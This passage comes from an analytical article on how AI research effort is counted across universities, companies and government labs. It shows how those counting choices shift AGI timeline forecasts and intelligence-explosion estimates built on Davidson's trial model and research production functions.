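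The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think they found a larger share of government systems than of company systems, because governments publish more about their machines. If they were twice as likely to find public capacity as company capacity, the true company share would have been nearly 60% in 2019 and about 90% in 2025. The shift toward companies would still be large, but it would have started from a higher share.

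The public sector may also have lost less AI research computing than the trend suggests. The largest public system in 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, served many sciences, and only part of its work was AI. Universities can rent time on company machines, which a count by ownership assigns to industry.

### Why the sector figures do not add up

Headcounts are hard to compare across sectors, partly because they don't measure how much time people spend on research. University headcounts include professors' teaching time. Companies rarely publish how much of their researchers' time goes to product work, so analysts tend to count company researchers as full-time.

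Whether doctoral students are counted can matter even more. The 141 departments that answered the 2025 Taulbee Survey had 19,052 doctoral students, an average of 135 each, while more than half had between 26 and 75 academic staff. The OECD counts students who do R&D as researchers, but a count based on university staff pages leaves most of them out. A person doing similar work at a company is an employee and so appears in staff counts.

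Companies have become "highly motivated to engage both professors and graduate students", according to *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019). Joint appointments can inflate FTE totals as well as headcounts. If a professor spends half the week at a company, but the university still counts the usual 40% of the professor's time as research and the company reports a full-time post, the professor adds 1.4 researcher-years to the total.

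Dollar totals are also hard to compare. Universities add overhead to grants to pay for buildings and administration, while companies may record those costs elsewhere in their accounts. Company pay is also much higher, and even some new graduates get offers at levels once meant for directors, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). When part of the pay comes in shares, the total also depends on whether they are valued when granted or when sold.

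Comparisons of funding also often mix research with construction. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025. That is about 90 times the US government's AI research budget for that year, but most of the spending was capital expenditure. The estimate of $35 billion to $80 billion for private AI research is 8 to 19 times the government's budget, and it covers companies worldwide, not just those in the US.

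Classified government work is usually missing from both budgets and paper counts, whereas a company that stops publishing may still report its staff and spending.

Company staff counts are not fully comparable with each other, either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had about 6,500 people on LinkedIn in 2025. But if 30% of OpenAI's people worked in sales, law, finance and similar jobs that Google handles outside DeepMind, only about 4,550 would be comparable with DeepMind's staff. Epoch AI points out that a count can also be too low, since some Google employees outside DeepMind work on AI. Epoch AI also tries to exclude part-time data contractors, so a company that outsources this work looks smaller than one that hires its own people.

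### One team in three sets of records

A hypothetical team shows how much these differences matter. It has two leaders who spend 40% of their time on the project, and six junior researchers and two engineers who work on it full time. The project takes 6.8 researcher-years by the OECD's definition, because the engineers count as technicians, and uses $1 million worth of computing. All the amounts below are assumptions.

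At a university, professors lead the team and doctoral students are the junior researchers. A grant pays $50,000 per student and $130,000 per engineer, plus 55% overhead, for a total of $868,000. The professors' salaries come from the teaching budget, and a government supercomputer provides free computing. The team publishes four papers, partly because the students need them to graduate.

At a company, all ten people appear as full-time research staff. The leaders earn $2 million each, the junior researchers $600,000 and the engineers $500,000, half of it in shares. The company spends $9.6 million on the team, including computing, and allows it to publish one paper.

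A government laboratory pays each leader $220,000, each junior researcher $150,000 and each engineer $140,000. It charges the project for 40% of the leaders' pay and all of the other staff's pay, and 60% overhead brings the total to $2.2 million. The computer belongs to another program. The team publishes two papers, unless the work is classified.

| | University | Company | Government laboratory |
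|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 6.8 (0.8 without students) | 10 | 6.8 (0 if classified) |
| Dollars | $0.87 million | $9.6 million ($5.3 million without shares) | $2.2 million (0 if classified) |
| Papers | 4 | 1 | 2 (0 if classified) |
| Dollars per researcher-year | $128,000 | $960,000 | $320,000 |

If a university, a company and a government lab each had a team making the same research effort, and the government work was public, the company would account for 14% of the papers, 42% of the researcher-years and 76% of the dollars.

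### How the move to industry distorts trends

These differences distort growth rates when people move between sectors. Suppose a field grows from 800 university researchers and 200 company researchers to 1,000 of each. Roughly as in the example, each university researcher writes 0.6 papers a year and costs $128,000, while each company researcher writes 0.1 papers and costs $960,000.

| | Before | After | Growth |
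|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2-fold |
| Papers | 500 | 700 | 1.4-fold |
| Dollars | $294 million | $1,088 million | 3.7-fold |

The paper count understates the growth in researchers, and spending overstates it. Papers per researcher fall by 30% in this example, from 0.5 to 0.35. If the same had happened in AI between 2013 and 2024, the 2.5-fold growth in papers would mean that researcher-years grew 3.6-fold. The size of the effect is unknown. Industry took about two-thirds of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada from 2010 to 2024, so a large shift to industry is plausible there, but the data do not cover China or Europe.

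Weighting papers by citations probably makes the error worse. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry, and that their work tends to be less novel and have less impact afterwards. The study used 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on innovation. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because companies tend to hire people just after their most successful work, and few researchers repeat such a success. But in a count weighted by citations, the whole decline would appear as lost research effort.

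A company can also distort the trend without hiring anyone. If a new secrecy policy cuts the output of its 1,000 researchers from 300 papers a year to 100, a paper-based estimate that ignores the change will miss two-thirds of the researchers.

### Surveys, individual records and ranges

A common R&D survey would solve the problem of different definitions. National statistics offices already ask companies and universities about R&D, but they would need to ask how much of it is AI. This is difficult because AI is "neither a well-defined scientific field nor a distinct industry" (AEI, *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, 2025). A bank and a car maker that both do AI research, for example, would have to use the same rule to separate it from other software work.

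Survey results also depend on who answers. The Taulbee Survey received responses from 179 departments in 2020 and 141 in 2025. If large departments respond more consistently than small ones, changes in who responds can look like changes in the field. The Computing Research Association now bases most of its trends on departments that answered every year. This makes the trends more reliable, but the group for doctoral programs has only 63 departments and excludes any that opened recently.

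The Survey of Earned Doctorates asks everyone who receives a research doctorate from a US institution about their plans. More than 90% have responded since it began in 1957, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The survey could provide a long record of new researchers, but it excludes people without a US doctorate and doesn't track later job changes.

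Following individuals over time would catch those later moves. Publication records alone do this poorly, because a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing looks the same as one who has left research. Employment and pay records can fill this gap. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a study that links data on individuals to academic publications, to measure the pay gap between sectors and what happens to researchers' papers and patents after they leave academia. These data may still not show how someone divides their time between research and product work.

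Until better records exist, the most practical remedy is to report a range for each sector and state the rules behind it. The total for the three invented teams ranges from 7.6 researcher-years, if students and classified work are excluded and the OECD's definition is applied to the company, to 23.6, if each institution's own numbers are used. Including doctoral students and excluding classified work narrows the range to between 13.6 and 16.8 researcher-years, all from the university and company teams. The remaining gap comes entirely from how the company counts its engineers and its leaders' time.

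## Forecasting AI progress from research inputs

Forecasters who use research inputs mostly need growth rates, so uncertainty about the number of researchers matters less to them than uncertainty about the trend. One method treats AI research as a long series of attempts at AGI and calculates the chance that one of the next attempts will succeed. Another estimates how much progress a given amount of research effort has produced.

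### Research as repeated trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed in all n trials so far, its chance of succeeding on the next is 1/(n + 2). With one trial a year since 1956, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But it implies that the Dartmouth participants should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

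Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

The chance on the first trial is 1/N, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. The estimate falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly sets v at 1, in which case the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

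m / (N + n + m − 1)

The choice of N has the largest effect. Davidson considered, among other things, how long ambitious technologies had taken to develop (a median of 75 years for 11 examples) and how rarely a technology transforms work. He settled on 1/300 a year, though he calls all his arguments for it fairly weak. With 64 years without AGI by 2020 and 16 more to come, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. Starting from 1/1,000 gives 1.5%, and 1/100 gives 8.9%.

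### Three definitions of a trial

Davidson compares three definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years, and a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI requires. If each researcher-year were a trial instead, most of a fast-growing field's chance of success would fall within about 20 years.

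A trial is a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, so each doubling counts as about 70 trials (ln 2 / ln 1.01 ≈ 70), whether the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000. At Davidson's central growth rate of 11% a year, the total doubles every 6.6 years, which gives about 10.5 trials a year. This adds up to 671 failed trials from 1956 to 2020 and 168 more by 2036.

To set the first-trial probability, Davidson asks how fast a typical research field grows. He uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. At that rate there are 4.2 trials a year, so a chance of 1/300 per year becomes about 1/1,270 per trial. The forecast is then:

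168 / (1,270 + 671 + 168 − 1) ≈ 8%

This is about twice the calendar-year figure because AI has grown faster than a typical field.

Davidson measures the growth of compute from the amount $1 bought in 1956 to the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020. He assumes that computing prices will fall 100-fold by 2036 and that the largest training run will then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. He also has to guess how to weigh compute against research. In one version, five doublings of compute count as much as one doubling of researcher-years. Other versions use rough estimates of the computing done by a human brain in 30 years, or by all nervous systems during evolution.

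| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more cumulative researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The percentages are chances of AGI by 2036. Half the weight in the central compute figure goes to versions that start counting much later than 1956, so faster growth in compute does not account for all of the rise from 8% to 15%. Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. It averages across the definitions and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

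### Errors in the growth rate

Davidson found no source that directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers. Estimates from his indirect sources range from 3% to 21% a year, with the highest based on conference attendance between 2011 and 2018. He prefers the 2019 AI Index figure of 11.4% a year, which is the growth in the number of peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades.

The table shows the effect of halving or doubling his central rate, with everything else unchanged.

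| Growth in researcher-years | Failed trials, 1956–2020 | New trials, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 344 | 86 | 5.1% |
| 11% a year | 671 | 168 | 8.0% |
| 22% a year | 1,279 | 320 | 11.1% |

A fourfold difference in growth changes the forecast by a factor of only 2.2. Faster growth adds future chances of success, but it also means more trials have already failed. If growth doubled to 22% only after 2020, the forecast would be 11.8%, because there would be fewer past failures but also fewer new trials while the cumulative total caught up.

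The newer AI Index series, with growth of 8.8% a year, would lower Davidson's central estimate to 7%. The assumed growth rate of a typical field has a larger effect. His estimate falls from 8% to 5.1% when he assumes that such a field grows by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%.

A constant proportional error in the yearly counts cancels out. If every count is three times too high, so are the cumulative totals for 1956 and 2020, and the number of 1% steps between them stays the same. An error that grows over time changes the number of steps. For example, if a widening definition of AI leaves the 1956 total correct but makes the 2020 total three times too high, it adds ln 3 / ln 1.01, or about 110, trials that never took place. If the definition keeps widening at the same pace until 2036, a forecast that should be 7.1% comes out at 8%.

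### The first trial

One objection to percentage-based trials is that their starting point is arbitrary. Counting from the first researcher-year would give an infinite number of trials, because the total rose from zero, so the forecaster has to choose a later starting point.

Davidson replies that AI technology did not start from zero in 1956. He assumes it was already growing steadily, so some relevant research had accumulated by then, and only later increases count as trials. At steady growth of 11% a year, for example, ten people working in 1956 imply a total of about 100 researcher-years by the end of that year. Starting from only 10 researcher-years would add about 230 failed trials and lower the forecast from 8% to 7.2%, if the first-trial probability stayed the same. For compute, he found that starting from $10 or $100 instead of $1 would raise the forecast by about one or two percentage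 points. The starting point is a matter of judgement, but it affects the result less than the growth rate does.

### From research effort to progress

Economists relate research effort to progress with a production function, an equation that gives the output from a set of inputs. A common form for AI research is:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this equation, A is the level of AI technology and dA/dt is how fast it improves. Many studies measure A as algorithmic efficiency, so halving the compute needed for a given result doubles A. R is research effort, λ adjusts for duplicated work, β measures how quickly further progress gets harder, and δ is a constant. Davidson used a simple version of the equation to justify his percentage-based trials. With diminishing returns, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises A by a fixed percentage.

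If effort and technology both grow at steady rates, λ/β can be calculated without knowing either parameter:

return to research = λ/β = ln(yearly growth factor of A) / ln(yearly growth factor of R)

If efficiency triples each year while cumulative research effort doubles, the return is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. This means each doubling of cumulative effort produces about 1.6 doublings of efficiency.

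In forecasts where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates if the return is above 1, because each gain in efficiency adds enough AI labor to more than offset the growing difficulty of further progress. If the return is below 1, progress slows down.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the return at 1.07. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, measured mainly by the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Staff at leading AI developers, the measure of research effort, grew about 2.4-fold a year. The paper also collects earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

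| Estimate | Software studied | Central | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

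Most of these ranges include values above and below 1, so they do not settle whether progress would accelerate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that with a return between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

The growth of efficiency is the least certain input. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. If research effort triples each year, those estimates imply returns between 0.4 and 2.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 11% for knowing the growth of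 research effort.

Errors in counting staff can still move the estimated return from above 1 to below it. The estimate is 1.07 if staff grew 2.4-fold a year, but it would be 1.44 at 1.9-fold and 0.80 at 3.2-fold, the low and high ends of Tadepalli's range. Staff counts also include people in sales and administration, whose share has grown at some companies. If the number of researchers only doubled each year while total staff grew 2.4-fold, the return would be 1.33.

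Overestimating growth in the number of researchers therefore makes AGI look nearer in Davidson's model, but makes a self-sustaining acceleration look less likely in a forecast based on a production function, because more effort appears to have been needed for the same progress.

The measure of research effort also has to cover the work that produced the progress. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by the 8.8% yearly growth in AI papers would give a return of about 11, which is much too high if a few fast-growing companies produced most of the efficiency gains. But those companies also build on research published elsewhere, so their staff growth probably overstates the growth in total effort.

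### Whether compute can replace researchers

AI could greatly increase the supply of research labor without increasing the number of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether labor can make up for a lack of compute. For each of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of compute, and the amount of compute used for research.

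They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labor can largely make up for limited compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually holds back progress no matter how much labor is available.

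The result depends on what researchers need compute for. When Whitfill and Wu used the raw amount of compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (roughly 1.3 to 3.9, within two standard errors). When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10 (roughly −0.9 to 0.7). Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

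Suppose labor and compute have equal weight in the production function, and a company gets ten times as much labor but no more compute. Its research effort grows 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, but does not grow if the elasticity is zero.

The main weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a changing ratio would. The assumption especially weakens the estimate based on large experiments, because it fixes the number of such experiments each company could run. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

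The estimate based on raw compute is not robust either. It fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. A value of 0.89 would make labor and compute weak complements.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and better methods may extend this ability.

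### Inputs that grow together

A deeper problem is that researchers and compute have grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose that research effort equals researchers^a × compute^(1 − a), and that both inputs triple every year. Effort then triples whatever the value of a, because 3^a × 3^(1 − a) = 3. An a of 0.2 would fit past data as well as an a of 0.8.

The two values lead to very different forecasts. If AI provided 100 times as much research labor with no extra compute, effort would grow 2.5-fold if *a* is 0.2 and 40-fold if *a* is 0.8. Telling the values apart requires data from periods when one input grew much faster than the other, or experiments that give similar teams different amounts of labor and compute.

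*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counts people in occupations relevant to AI research. It calculates the weight of capital from 2017 data instead of estimating the weights from the shared trend, but the right weight for 2017 may be wrong for 1980. The series also has only one observation per decade before 2000, too few to show the boom and bust of the 1980s.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and scientists, then tests more flexible equations. In its forecast, compute grows faster than the number of scientists, so the extra compute would add less if scientists were harder to replace than assumed.

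Growth in compute also makes efficiency harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the apparent progress from research may therefore depend on larger training runs, and would slow if compute stopped growing.

### The forecasts in late 2026

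Davidson's assumption about researchers has held up better than his assumptions about compute. Up to 2024, AI papers grew somewhat more slowly than the 11% a year he assumed for researchers. But his lower spending assumption, a $100 million training run by 2036, implies a largest run of about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 came close to that in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26. About 97% of the compute trials that this assumption spread over 16 years took place in the first five. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach the compute implied by his $100 billion assumption around the start of 2030.

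AI does not yet meet Davidson's definition of AGI, which requires doing virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. This is consistent with a forecast that gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036.

But the trial model is now a poor guide because it ignores how close AI systems have come to AGI. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's R&D work on its own, with people giving only broad supervision. By August the share was 26%. In the calendar-year version, 2026 still counts as the 70th failure, and the chance of AGI over the next ten years falls to 2.6%. Davidson intended his method only as a starting point, and he lists its failure to account for recent progress among its weaknesses.

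In a production-function forecast from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether AI was contributing enough to research for a self-sustaining acceleration. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimated that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. With a return to research of 1, each point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their productivity gain.

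This conclusion also depends on measured inputs. If the return to research were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and the reported gain would slightly exceed it.

According to METR's October review, progress at Anthropic has sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate, but that does not show that the acceleration could continue without more staff and chips. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. The survey used a different measure from METR's, but a near-doubling of the rate of progress at one company by 2026 makes those chances look low.

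AI agents now make staff growth a worse measure of research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency and staff both tripled in a year but agents helped raise research effort fourfold, a calculation based on staff would give a return of 1 instead of the correct 0.79.
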